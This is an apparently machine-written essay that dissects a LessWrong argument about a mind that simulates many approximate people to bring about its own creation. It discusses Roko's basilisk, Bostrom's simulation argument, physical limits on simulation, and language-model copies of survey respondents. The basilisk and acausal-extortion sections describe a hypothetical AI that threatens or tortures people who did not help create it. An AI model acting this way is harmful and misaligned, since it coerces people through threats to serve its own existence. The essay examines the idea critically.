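# The argument that a mind could bring about its own creation by simulating vast numbers of approximate minds

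## The argument and where it comes from

According to one argument, a powerful mind could help bring about the creation of minds like itself by simulating a vast number of people. The argument comes from a question thread on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence. The mind wants to exist in as much of reality as possible. There may be people somewhere, perhaps in universes it can never reach, whose choices could lead to a mind like it, so it simulates a great range of such people. It has no exact copies of them, but on this argument it does not need any, because the simulated people only have to be good enough that they cannot tell they live in a simulation. Real people in the same position cannot tell either, so they have some reason to choose as the simulator would like. The questioner also concluded that whoever is doing the reasoning might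 be a poor likeness of somebody else and would have no way to find out.

The whole argument took up a few sentences in one comment. The questioner hoped it was wrong and wanted somebody to find the mistake. Most people who replied thought there was one, but they disagreed about where it was. The argument remains a conjecture with many parts, any of which may be wrong.

Ideas of this kind have upset some people. According to a post of 23 May 2023, *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the moderators of LessWrong heard from a new user with such worries about once a month, and a general answer tended to lead to another question about a special case. This is a good reason to separate the premises, since a special case usually affects only one of them. The thread is later than the post, because the questioner refers to the post. The questioner later withdrew their comments, but a copy from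 January 2026 still contains them.

The thread was about acausal extortion. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) describes acausal interactions as ones in which agents influence each other without communication or any other causal action. This influence supposedly comes from shared reasoning, because two people who work through the same problem in the same way can each treat their own decision as a guide to the other's. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* defines the friendly case, trade, as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. An earlier question thread, *Is acausal extortion possible?*, describes the unfriendly case, in which one agent uses a negative incentive to influence the other. The questioner wanted a single clear reason to set the unfriendly case aside, stronger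 than the usual reasons for refusing "Pascal's mugger", a stranger who promises an astronomically large payoff in return for the contents of your wallet.

### Four roles

The idea that the simulated people could be inexact came up in the thread as a reply to an objection. One participant had put the chance of a future mind reviving and punishing any given person at around one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. That outcome required a series of unlikely events, the first being that enough of the person's brain state survives for somebody to reconstruct them. The questioner replied that the simulator needs no such record if it simulates a wide enough range of possible people. The participant had partly expected this reply, and held that punishing random simulated people in place of someone long dead made the scenario no more likely. The questioner guessed that a person's response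 could change the odds by more than one in a thousand. Neither of them gave a calculation, and the gap of seven orders of magnitude between their figures mostly reflects how little evidence they had.

The same participant then asked for labels. Entity A can emulate and control entity B. A believes that its control over B somehow influences C, who lives in the distant past or in an imagined mathematical construct, and A wants C to create D in C's own disconnected timeline. The letters translate into four roles:

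- The simulator (A) runs the simulations and wants others to create minds like itself.
- An approximate mind (B) is a simulated mind that resembles a possible person without copying any actual person exactly.
- A possible creator (C) is an unsimulated person whose choices could lead to the creation of a mind like the simulator.
- The created being (D) is the mind that a possible creator would bring about.

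The participant suspected a trick in the use of the word "you", and the labels show where it could happen. The questioner had written of people in a position to create "you", addressing the simulator (A). But A already exists, so no possible creator (C) elsewhere can create it. C can create D, a different being in a different place, and "you" is used for both A and D. The word "I" is ambiguous in a similar way. Whoever says "I might be an imperfect simulation" is either an approximate mind (B), who can create nothing outside the simulation, or C, whom A does not control. No single individual is both in A's power and able to give A what it wants. The argument therefore needs a substitute for identity on both sides. A has to care about D roughly as it cares about itself, and C has to reason as someone who might be B.

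Instead of filling in the four labels, the questioner turned to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor who has already acted on a forecast of one's choice, and reassigned A, B and C to its parts. That puzzle has no D. The participant left the conversation soon afterwards, suspecting that the two of them disagreed about who the actors were and how one could bear on another. The exchange shows that the short version of the argument leaves out some of its most important premises, but it doesn't refute the argument.

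### The premises

Written out with the roles kept apart, the argument needs at least the following:

1. A simulator can give approximate minds enough detail that they cannot tell that they live in a simulation.
2. It can run so wide a range of approximate minds that some of them resemble possible creators about whom it knows nothing in particular.
3. The approximate minds are conscious, so that a conscious person cannot rule out being one of them.
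4. A possible creator who has no evidence either way should give real weight to the possibility of being an approximate mind.
5. Approximate minds and possible creators tend to choose alike for the same reasons, so that a policy of treating approximate minds according to their choices bears on what possible creators choose.
6. Possible creators exist in parts of reality where the simulator does not, and a created being there counts, for the simulator, as more of its own existence.
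7. Once it exists, the simulator still has reason to pay for the simulations and to treat the approximate minds as the plan requires.
8. Simulators with other aims do not give possible creators equally strong reasons to do something else.

If all eight premises hold, possible creators have some reason to create a mind like the simulator, and the simulator has some reason to run its simulations. The strength of these reasons can vary because most of the premises can hold to different degrees. If each premise had an even chance of being true and all were independent, the chance that all eight hold would be 1 in 256. The even chances are invented and the premises are not independent, so this number only illustrates how quickly the probability falls as premises are added.

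The premises also leave open whether the simulator rewards or punishes, and the argument has the same structure in both cases. The thread was about threats, but one participant thought a future mind would be more likely to reward the people who helped create it than to punish those who did not.

### Bostrom's simulation argument

The first half of the argument, up to the thought that one might be living in a simulation, has a much better-known relative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a draft of the paper he published in 2003, argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

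- Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have most of the technology that physical law and available resources permit.
- Any posthuman civilization is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history, or of variations on it.
- We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning behind this trilemma is a count of people. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of human-level civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, $f_I$ the fraction of posthuman civilizations that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and $N_I$ the average number of such simulations that an interested civilization runs. Each simulation covers a whole history up to the posthuman stage, and so holds about as many people as a real history does. For every real history there are then, on average, $f_P f_I N_I$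 simulated ones, and the share of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_P f_I N_I}{f_P f_I N_I + 1}$$

where the 1 in the denominator stands for the real history. Take some invented numbers. If one civilization in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, there are 100 simulated histories for each real one and the share is 100/101, or about 99%. If only one posthuman civilization in a hundred million is interested, the share falls to about one in ten thousand.

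On Bostrom's estimates of future computing power, $N_I$ is enormous, so the share is close to one unless $f_P$ or $f_I$ is close to zero. These three possibilities are the three propositions. To get from the share to what a person should believe, Bostrom adds the "bland indifference principle", which states that someone with no evidence of which observer they are should match their credence that they are simulated to the share.

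One can accept all of this without believing that we live in a simulation, since either of the other two propositions may be true instead. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the third a "substantial probability" but declines to put a number on it. He also thinks it currently has no very radical implications for how people ought to live, and recommends brushing one's teeth and being kind to people and animals either way.

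### Roko's basilisk

The second half of the argument, in which a mind gives people a reason to create it, derives from a thought experiment that a LessWrong user called Roko posted on 23 July 2010. Roko used ideas from decision theory to argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but had not worked to create it. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains that the name "basilisk" comes from the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk.

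Other users broadly rejected Roko's argument, objecting that the kind of agent he described would have no real reason to follow through. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, banned discussion of the subject there for several years, as part of a general policy against spreading information that might harm the people who learn it. According to Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, the ban backfired by drawing attention to a taboo topic, and a number of outside websites began to pass the story on. People who wrote about the affair often left out that Roko's arguments were never generally accepted on the site where he posted them, which is the first point in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*.

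Roko's AI is concerned with people who had heard of it and done nothing. The simulator in the later thread deals with people it may know nothing about, including people in other universes, so the objection about lost brain records no longer applies. But while an AI in Roko's scenario could in principle look for traces of particular individuals, the later simulator has to guess at the whole range of people who might be able to create something like it. It also has to care about what happens in places it will never hear from.

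### Reaching the unsimulated

Bostrom's simulators need not affect anyone outside their simulations. They may run them for science or for amusement, and their motive doesn't change the number of simulated minds. Bostrom mentions that simulators might reward their creatures according to how they behave, but that too would involve only the simulators and the simulated. The simulator in the LessWrong thread, by contrast, must influence possible creators, who are by definition not in any simulation, or its plan fails.

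Suppose that of every hundred people in a certain position, ninety-nine are approximate minds and one is a possible creator. By Bostrom's argument, each of the hundred should be 99% confident of living in a simulation, and his argument ends there. This does not yet help the simulator, because its creation depends on the one possible creator. The other ninety-nine cannot create anything outside the simulation, even if they all do as the simulator wishes. The simulator cannot send the possible creator a message, or reward or punish that person, so it could influence them only acausally, which Bostrom's argument does not involve.

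The two arguments overlap at $f_I$, the fraction of civilizations with an interest in running simulations. A plan that let a mind bring about more minds like itself would provide a motive for simulating people, which would count against Bostrom's second proposition. But the motive exists only if the plan works, so it would be circular to use the motive to show that simulators are common and then use that to show that the plan works.

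The premises depend on different kinds of evidence. Whether approximate minds would fail to notice their situation (premise 1) depends on how much of a world a simulator has to fill in, which is partly a question about computing. Whether they could cover unknown people (premise 2) depends on how many ways possible creators could differ. Premise 3 involves the philosophy of consciousness, since a simulated mind that notices nothing wrong might experience nothing. Premise 4 is about self-locating belief, meaning belief about who, where or when one is. Premise 5 belongs to decision theory, where philosophers disagree about whether a choice can count for anything beyond what it causes. Premise 6 relies on Max Tegmark's mathematical universe hypothesis, the claim that physical reality is a mathematical structure and that all such structures exist. It also requires some sense in which a mind can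 exist in "more" of an infinite reality. Premise 7 faces the objection Roko's readers raised in 2010, that a mind which already exists has no need to spend resources on its own creation. Premise 8 depends on what other simulators might want and whether their incentives would cancel out.

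## How much detail keeps a simulated mind from noticing

The first premise requires that an approximate mind be unable to tell that it lives in a simulation. This requirement is easier to meet than one might expect, because people check very little of the world they live in.

### Detail on demand

Bostrom argues in his 2003 paper that a simulator only needs enough detail to keep people from noticing irregularities as they go about their lives in the normal way. The simulator doesn't have to reproduce the whole universe down to the quantum level, which Bostrom concedes would be impossible without radically new physics. It can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. It can store distant stars in highly compressed form, because people only see the few properties visible from Earth or from a spacecraft in the solar system. Everyday objects in inhabited places may need continuous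 simulation, but the simulator can fill in smaller things when somebody looks.

Suppose a student puts a drop of pond water under a microscope. Until then, the simulation may have represented the drop only as a small amount of greenish water. Because the simulator is running the student's brain, it can detect the intention to look and make up plausible microbes before the student's eye reaches the eyepiece. Once the student has drawn one of them in a notebook, the drawing has to stay the same, and a classmate who looks a moment later has to see similar creatures. The simulator therefore keeps a record of what people have seen and can throw away the rest. Video games already do some of this. Bostrom points out in his FAQ that graphics engines typically draw only what a player can see, and that some games generate new landscape as the player walks into it.

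Computers are harder to fake because people build them to exploit microscopic events that nobody watches, and then check the results. If a simulated computer multiplies two large numbers, the answer has to be right, so the simulation may have to track every logic element in the machine. Bostrom thought this would take very little of a posthuman civilization's computing power, although he noted that simulating our machines might one day take more than simulating our nervous systems. This matters more for the LessWrong argument than it did for his, since anyone able to create a powerful mind would probably be using a great many computers.

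If a simulated person notices an error, the simulator can edit that person's brain, or go back to a saved point a few seconds earlier and run the scene again without the error. For instance, if a student sees a microbe flicker out of existence, the simulator can delete the memory or restart from just before the student looked. Either repair is easy within the first few seconds but becomes harder once the student has told the class and posted a video, because the simulator then has to find and alter every trace.

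### Bostrom's estimates

Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate one brain. The first scales up from a piece of the retina whose function researchers have reproduced on a computer, and comes to about $10^{14}$ operations per second. The second, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, is between $10^{16}$ and $10^{17}$. Simulating the inner workings of synapses might take more, though Bostrom expects that brains contain a lot of redundancy that a more reliable machine could do without. Simulating sensory input adds almost nothing, since the senses deliver at most about $10^8$ bits per second. He therefore uses the computing power needed for the brain as his estimate for the person's whole experience.

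To get from one brain to all of human history, he multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by the length of their lives:

$$10^{11}\ \text{people} \times 50\ \text{years} \times 3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year} = 1.5\times10^{20}\ \text{seconds}$$

At $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, this comes to between $1.5\times10^{34}$ and $1.5\times10^{37}$ operations. Bostrom's paper has $10^{33}$ to $10^{36}$, which is about fifteen times too low. For the computer he uses another author's rough figure of $10^{42}$ operations per second for a machine with the mass of a large planet. Even with the higher estimate for the brain, the division gives

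$$\frac{1.5\times10^{37}\ \text{operations}}{10^{42}\ \text{operations per second}} = 1.5\times10^{-5}\ \text{seconds}$$

So the planet-sized computer could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in 15 millionths of a second. Bostrom says this would take less than a millionth of the computer's output for one second. His error doesn't affect the argument, because the computer could still simulate more than 60,000 complete histories every second.

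The figure of $10^{42}$ is much less certain than the arithmetic, because it comes from an unpublished manuscript about a machine that nobody has built. The estimate also leaves out the work of inventing details, watching for suspicion and patching errors. Simulating the brains of eight billion living people would take about $8\times10^{26}$ operations per second at the higher estimate, and the planet-sized computer would have roughly $10^{15}$ times that capacity. If the figure is anywhere near right, the extra work could take a trillion times as much computation as the brains and the simulation would still run faster than real time.

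### Vazza's calculation

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza came to the opposite conclusion. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues that no universe with physics like ours could simulate ours, however advanced its technology. He starts from a physical limit on how much information a region of space can hold:

$$I_{max} = \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

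Here $E$ is the energy in the region (including the energy equivalent of its mass), $R$ is its radius, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. Thermodynamics then sets a minimum price of $k_B T \ln 2$ for erasing one bit, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of the computer's surroundings. Vazza generously assumes a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, that of the background radiation in space, at which a bit costs about $2.6\times10^{-16}$ erg. (Ten million ergs make a joule.) Multiplying the number of bits by the price gives the energy needed just to load the data. He does this for three cases:

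| What the simulation covers | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to load the data (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe in full detail | $1.6\times10^{-33}$ | $3.5\times10^{124}$ | $8.9\times10^{108}$ |
| The Earth in full detail | $1.6\times10^{-33}$ | $9.8\times10^{74}$ | $2.6\times10^{59}$ |
| The Earth in coarser detail | $1.2\times10^{-21}$ | $1.65\times10^{51}$ | $4.3\times10^{35}$ |

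The first case needs about $3\times10^{30}$ times the energy in the visible universe, which is about $2.7\times10^{78}$ erg. Loading the Earth in full detail would take about as much energy as converting a globular cluster of stars into energy would release, and each further step of the simulation would take roughly the same amount again.

In the third case, Vazza bases the level of detail on neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet almost without interacting with it. The most energetic ones he considers, detected by the IceCube observatory at the South Pole, have energies that correspond to a wavelength of about $1.2\times10^{-21}$ centimetres, and he requires the simulation to be that fine all the way through the Earth. Loading the data would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but running the simulation is much harder. Light crosses that distance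 in $4.1\times10^{-32}$ seconds, so each simulated second needs about $2.4\times10^{31}$ steps. The best computer Vazza considers, a microscopic black hole, performs at most $5.6\times10^{17}$ operations per bit per second, so one simulated second would take about $4.2\times10^{13}$ seconds, or 1.3 million years. (The paper gives 14 million because of a conversion error.) On his less favourable assumption about temperature, it would take around 100 million years.

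Nobody inside the simulation would notice the delay, because their thoughts would slow down along with everything else. But running slowly wouldn't save any energy. Vazza assumes that each step of simulating the Earth in full detail uses as much energy as loading the data. If the same is true of the coarser Earth, one simulated second would use about $10^{67}$ erg, more than the energy equivalent of all the mass in the Milky Way. Vazza also tries steps of $10^{-20}$ seconds, about the shortest interval measured in a laboratory. The simulation still runs slower than real time and needs between $10^{44}$ and $10^{47}$ erg per second, where the upper figure is the output of a very bright quasar.

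### Simulating physics and simulating experience

Bostrom replies that calculations like Vazza's don't address his argument, because they assume a fully comprehensive simulation and his argument never required one. He adds that even if comprehensive simulations were possible, a simulator could run a vastly larger number of simplified ones with the same resources, so we would probably not be in a comprehensive one.

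The two sets of numbers support him. Vazza's coarser Earth needs about $4\times10^{82}$ single-bit updates for each simulated second, while the brains of everyone alive need about $8\times10^{26}$ operations on Bostrom's higher estimate. Two estimates of the same quantity are unlikely to differ by 55 orders of magnitude, and these measure different things, since Vazza calculated the computation needed to simulate the physics and Bostrom calculated what is needed to simulate the people.

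Vazza also concedes in a footnote that a simulator could supply astrophysicists with fake data using modest resources. This weakens his third case, because neutrinos also reach people as data, recorded by sensors in the Antarctic ice. A simulator that can fake a telescope image could presumably fake those records without tracking any neutrino through the Earth's core.

In his conclusion, Vazza accepts that there is no obvious computing limit on simulating a single brain and letting it hallucinate everything else. He thinks the difficulty starts when several people share a consistent world, because once they do physical experiments, the simulation soon needs a detailed model of the Earth. Edge and Brown (2026) responded in the same journal with *Commentary: Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. In their essay about the exchange, *Physicists Keep Refuting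 the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they complain that Vazza asserts the need for this detailed model without arguing for it. They think a shared world needs consistent answers wherever somebody inquires and nothing at all elsewhere. In an April 2026 Mastodon post, Vazza stood by his paper, saying that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test and could not see how to test the solipsistic ones.

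Bostrom, Edge and Brown have the stronger argument on the main point, but part of Vazza's objection stands because nobody has estimated how much computation it would take to keep the simulation consistent. Scientists reanalyse each other's samples years later, and every detail the simulator invents restricts what it can invent next. Bostrom leaves this work to a superintelligent AI. The spare factor of $10^{15}$ suggests that a simulator would have enough computing power for it, but that factor depends on the same rough figure for the planet-sized computer.

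Vazza's numbers also rule out computing whole planets from the particles up in a universe like ours. The simulator in the LessWrong argument therefore couldn't let people evolve there and see who turned up. It would have to start with guesses about what people are like and then fill in a world around them. The people in that world might notice nothing wrong even if the guesses were bad.

None of this applies to a simulator whose universe has different physics. Vazza generated a million imaginary universes, varying six physical constants at random over twenty orders of magnitude, and found combinations that would make the coarser simulation of Earth feasible. He regards universes with entirely different laws as untestable. The LessWrong argument allows for simulators in such universes, so Vazza's result can't exclude them, though it gives no reason to think they exist.

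### Physical tests

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) proposed a way to look for direct signs of a simulation in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*. They supposed that our universe is an early simulation that runs on a grid of points, like the grids physicists use to calculate the behaviour of quarks. A grid has preferred directions, so the most energetic cosmic rays might show a slight pattern aligned with it. From the highest recorded cosmic-ray energies, they calculated that the points could be at most about $2\times10^{-25}$ centimetres apart. This limit applies only to simulations that use such a grid, and it isn't evidence that we are in one.

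Bostrom sees little reason to expect a superintelligent simulator to use such a crude method, since human physicists already use improved grids that remove this kind of artefact. A uniform grid across the observable universe would also waste enormous computing power. He makes a similar reply to Ringel and Kovrizhin, who showed in 2017 that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. A simulator could use quantum computers, or it could tamper with the readings on people's instruments. If it can alter readings, an experiment that finds no sign of a simulation is only weak evidence against one.

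Bostrom also reports Preston Greene's argument that people who found experimental proof that they were in a simulation would begin to diverge from unsimulated people, which would make them less useful for studying how unsimulated people behave. The simulator in the LessWrong argument has the same concern, because it wants approximate minds to stay in the position of possible creators. Merely thinking about the argument doesn't cause divergence, since simulated and unsimulated people can both do it and reach the same conclusions.

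### Convincing worlds and unquestioning minds

A simulator can keep people from noticing the simulation by making a world in which careful people find nothing wrong, or by making minds that are bad at finding things wrong. Dreams mostly work the second way. Bostrom uses them to make convincing simulations seem more feasible. Without any technology, the human brain usually keeps us from realising that we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of fantastic anomalies and we know what being awake is like. A simulated person might have no other world to compare with.

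Dreams are fair evidence that the standard is easy to meet, but they are also a warning that even a poor copy of a mind can meet it. A dreamer may chat with a dead grandmother in a kitchen that has turned into a railway station and find nothing odd about it. The kitchen is a poor copy of any real one, but the dreamer is also temporarily a poor copy of the waking person, who would object at once.

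Something milder happens in waking life, when people feel they see a whole scene in sharp colour although their vision becomes much less precise a few degrees from the centre of gaze. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister make this observation in a paper quoted in the essay on Edge and Brown's commentary. People don't notice the missing detail because it is there whenever they turn to look. Zheng and Meister also estimate that people use only about 10 bits per second to perceive the world and make decisions, compared with the $10^8$ that Bostrom allows for the senses. A simulator would need more than 10 bits per second because people can turn their attention anywhere, but it might need far less than $10^8$ if it could predict where they would look next.

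Even a mind with excellent judgement can meet the standard in a world that resembles nothing outside the simulation. People who grew up on a simulated planet with two moons, where water at sea level boils at 60 degrees, would find this normal, and their scientists would get 60 every time they measured the boiling point. They would have no reason for suspicion, even though they might not resemble any possible creator. Whether a mind notices anything wrong depends on how it fits its own surroundings, so meeting the unnoticed standard shows nothing about its accuracy, which depends on how well it matches somebody outside them.

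Tampering affects accuracy in different ways. If the simulator deletes the student's memory of the flickering microbe, the student ends up roughly where an unsimulated student, who saw no flicker, would have been. If it makes the student less inclined to question things in general, other decisions will change too, perhaps including the one that the simulator cares about. (Whether a mind that somebody has altered can trust its own reasoning is a separate problem.)

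### Three standards

The phrase "good enough" can refer to the unnoticed standard, which supports premise 1, or to either of two others, which support different premises:

- A simulation meets the *conscious standard* if it has enough detail, of the right kind, for the simulated mind to have experiences (premise 3).
- It meets the *same-choice standard* if the simulated mind is enough like a possible creator that the two tend to choose alike for the same reasons (premise 5).

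Bostrom's paper has an example that might meet the unnoticed standard but not the conscious one. He imagines simulations that contain only one or a few people in full, surrounded by "shadow-people" with just enough detail that the others don't get suspicious. A shadow-person without experiences wouldn't notice anything wrong, because it wouldn't be aware of anything. Bostrom isn't sure that something could behave exactly like a human being and have no experiences, and theories of consciousness disagree about it. It is easier to imagine a conscious mind that does notice. In his FAQ, Bostrom suggests that simulators could make a window pop up in front of someone with a message about the simulation, and a conscious person who read it would then know they were in one.

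A mind can meet both of these standards and still fail the same-choice standard. Any two people are conscious, and neither can prove that they are not in a simulation, yet they often make different choices. One might go along with what the simulator wants, while the other resents the pressure and refuses. An approximate mind could have experiences as rich as anyone's and suspect nothing, yet be useless for predicting what a particular possible creator would do.

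A simulated mind that makes the same choices as the original may still lack experiences or have noticed the simulation. Two calculators from different manufacturers both show 56 for 7 times 8, and for the same reason, but presumably neither experiences anything. A program might likewise work through a person's reasons without having experiences, unless such reasoning requires them. And someone who refuses all threats on principle would refuse whether or not they knew about the simulation, so a simulated counterpart who had found out could still make the same choice.

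A simulator can therefore use its resources on the wrong kind of detail. It could render every microbe in the pond and still get the student's decision wrong because it gave the student a slightly different childhood. If the student never looks at the microbes, leaving them out need not change the decision.

Bostrom's estimates cover only part of the computation the LessWrong argument needs. He estimates that replicating a human brain's computations takes $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, and he assumes that doing so in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses, is sufficient for consciousness. A small addition for the senses and surroundings keeps the person from noticing the simulation. But simulating a brain takes about the same amount of computation whoever it belongs to, and the estimates leave out the work of finding out how a possible creator's brain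 is arranged.

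## Covering an unknown person with many approximate minds

In the LessWrong argument, the simulator has no record of a possible creator's brain, so it simulates enough different minds that a few should come close to the possible creator by chance. With a complete record, it would need to make only one accurate copy.

Suppose the simulator knows everything about a woman except whether she is left-handed, whether she has a brother and whether she grew up by the sea. She could be any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 women, so eight approximate minds cover every case. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number. The answer to such a question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, so if $n$ bits about a person are missing, covering every case takes $2^n$ minds.

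### How far brute force reaches

Bostrom's planet-sized computer performs about $10^{42}$ operations per second, and his higher estimate for a brain is $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$. Dividing one by the other gives the number of minds the computer could run at once in real time:

$$\frac{10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{25} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10^{42}}{10^{16}} = 10^{26}$$

Since $10^{25}$ is about $2^{83}$ and $10^{26}$ is about $2^{86}$, the computer could cover every version of a person about whom 83 to 86 bits are missing.

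Changing the inputs hardly changes this result. With Bostrom's lower estimate of $10^{14}$ operations per second for a brain, the computer reaches 93 bits. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, gives a much higher requirement for a human-scale model, about $10^{19}$ operations per second, which lowers the figure to 76 bits. A trillion planet-sized computers would add 40 bits. If the simulator ran each mind for only the hour in which it makes its decision, then replaced it with a new one, and continued this for fifty years, it would gain another 19 bits.

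A brain contains far more information than that. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory, or roughly $10^{16}$ bits. Much of this must describe features that all human brains share, so fewer bits, perhaps far fewer, set one person apart. But even if only one bit in a billion matters, that leaves ten million bits, which have $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ possible combinations. That number has about three million digits, while the number of minds the computer can run has 26 or 27 digits.

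The simulator can save some work by accepting approximate matches. If it is content for a fraction $d$ of the $n$ missing bits to be wrong, the number of minds it needs falls to about

$$2^{\,n(1-H(d))}, \qquad H(d) = -d\log_2 d-(1-d)\log_2(1-d)$$

This is a standard result of information theory for bits that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the simulator accepts errors in 10% of the bits, the planet-sized computer can cover about 160 missing bits instead of 83 to 86. At 20% it can cover about 300, and at 30% about 700. At 50% no search is needed, because coin tosses get half the bits right on average. A simulator that accepted 49% errors would still face a coverage problem of about three trillion bits for a whole brain.

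Brute force can therefore cover an unknown person if a few hundred facts describe them well enough, but it can't cover every possible brain. Whether a few hundred facts are enough depends on how similar two minds must be to make the same choice, which nobody has measured.

### Sampling typical people

Most combinations of traits are very unlikely to occur in a real person, and a simulator that knows what people are usually like can skip them. Suppose people vary on 100 independent yes-or-no traits, and 90% of people share the same answer on each. There are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$, too many for the planet-sized computer to run at once. But a typical person differs from the majority on about ten traits, and any particular combination with ten differences occurs in about one in $10^{14}$ people. If the computer drew $10^{25}$ people at random from this population, it would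 produce that combination about 80 billion times.

The same sample would almost certainly miss somebody who differs from the majority on 40 traits, because that person's exact combination turns up once in about $6\times10^{42}$ draws. Running all $10^{30}$ combinations, one batch after another, would reach such a person sooner. Sampling saves effort but is likely to miss unusual people, and somebody in a position to create a powerful mind may well be unusual.

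The simulator could sample from the kind of person who creates powerful minds. It presumably knows who created it, which gives it some evidence about what such people are like. But this evidence comes from one history in one universe, and possible creators elsewhere may have different bodies, languages and worries. If their traits are distributed differently, the simulator will fill its sample with people who are typical only of its own surroundings.

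Covering every case avoids this problem, but it doesn't show the simulator which people exist. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes a library of all possible books, arranged alphabetically. Finding a book there takes as much effort as writing it, because the reader has to choose every letter in turn. A complete collection of possible minds would have the same limitation. By running them all, the simulator could find out which ones go along with its wishes, but not which ones resemble anyone outside the simulation. A sample drawn from realistic frequencies does let the simulator estimate how real people would choose, though the estimate is only as good as the frequencies.

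One vague mind may not be able to stand for many people at once, because a running mind has to do something definite when somebody asks about its childhood. If the simulator has left the childhood blank, the mind will either find a gap or make something up, and whatever it makes up turns it into one particular person among the many it was supposed to represent. Moravec suggests that one approximation could cover several cases when he compares it to an image in soft focus, which blurs several worlds together, but his comparison belongs to a philosophy in which simulations are only views of worlds that exist anyway.

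### Resurrection by simulation

The idea of making up for lost records by simulating everybody predates the LessWrong thread, and its earlier advocates mostly wanted to bring back the dead. Alexey Turchin's *Back to the Future* credits the physicist Frank Tipler with a proposal to resurrect all possible minds using the computing resources of a collapsing universe. Paul Almond then suggested in 2006 that a random generator based on quantum events could do it with less computation. In Turchin's own version, a benevolent superintelligence rescues people from past suffering by creating minds that remember the suffering and find that it has stopped.

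The generator produces a file of random bits and checks whether the file describes a mind, for example by reading the bits as the connection strengths of a neural network. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. One machine would then produce every possible file across the branches, and no single branch would have to run all the minds.

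If a person takes $n$ bits to describe, the branches in which the machine produces that person have a total weight of $2^{-n}$. This is the same as the probability of guessing all the bits at once, so spreading the guesses across branches doesn't improve the odds. Turchin also treats weight as important. He asks why anyone should create more copies if all possible copies already exist, and answers that the existing ones may have too little weight for a suffering person to expect to become one of them.

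Turchin therefore proposes that benevolent superintelligences in different universes share the work. Each chooses a part at random, without communicating with the others, and after enough attempts they have done almost all of it. Random choice is somewhat wasteful, because if there are as many superintelligences as parts, they leave about 37% of the parts undone. Ten times as many would leave only about one part in 20,000. The greater difficulty is the number of universes required, since sharing the work among $10^{100}$ universes adds only 332 bits to what each could cover alone. Turchin accepts that the computation would be enormous and expects that a superintelligence would find better methods.

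Turchin's plan also depends on a theory of personal identity under which a sufficiently similar mind is the same person, whatever its origin. The LessWrong argument doesn't, because an approximate mind only has to resemble a possible creator. But a single faint copy of everyone probably wouldn't be enough, since the argument works only if possible creators take seriously that they might be among the copies.

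A more modest approach would rebuild the dead from records, such as letters, photographs, DNA and the memories of people who knew them. But a record can't supply more bits than it contains. A file of 128,000 characters, at eight bits each, holds about a million bits. If a brain holds $10^{16}$, such a file would still leave about 9,999,999,999,000,000 missing. The simulator could try to fill them in by simulating the person's upbringing, but small errors early in a life lead to different friends, different books and eventually a different adult. The simulator would also have no records of a possible creator in another universe.

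### Language models as copies of survey respondents

Researchers have begun to measure how closely a computer can approximate a real person from a limited record. They give information about one person to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. They then compare its answers with the person's own.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built such copies of 1,052 adults in the United States. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The participants also answered 150 core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. People often contradict themselves, so their agreement with their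 own earlier answers gives a fairer standard than 100%. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, for its main results:

| Source of the predicted answers | Answers that match the person's | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
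| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on similar copies made from survey data, explains that a score of 100% in the last column means the copy matches the person as well as the person's own repeated answers do. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported 83% for interviews alone and 86% for interviews combined with surveys.

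These scores look high partly because people are alike. A program that gave everybody the most common answer would get 75% of the way to them. Most of the improvement also came from a small part of the record. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so adding much more information of the same kind helps little.

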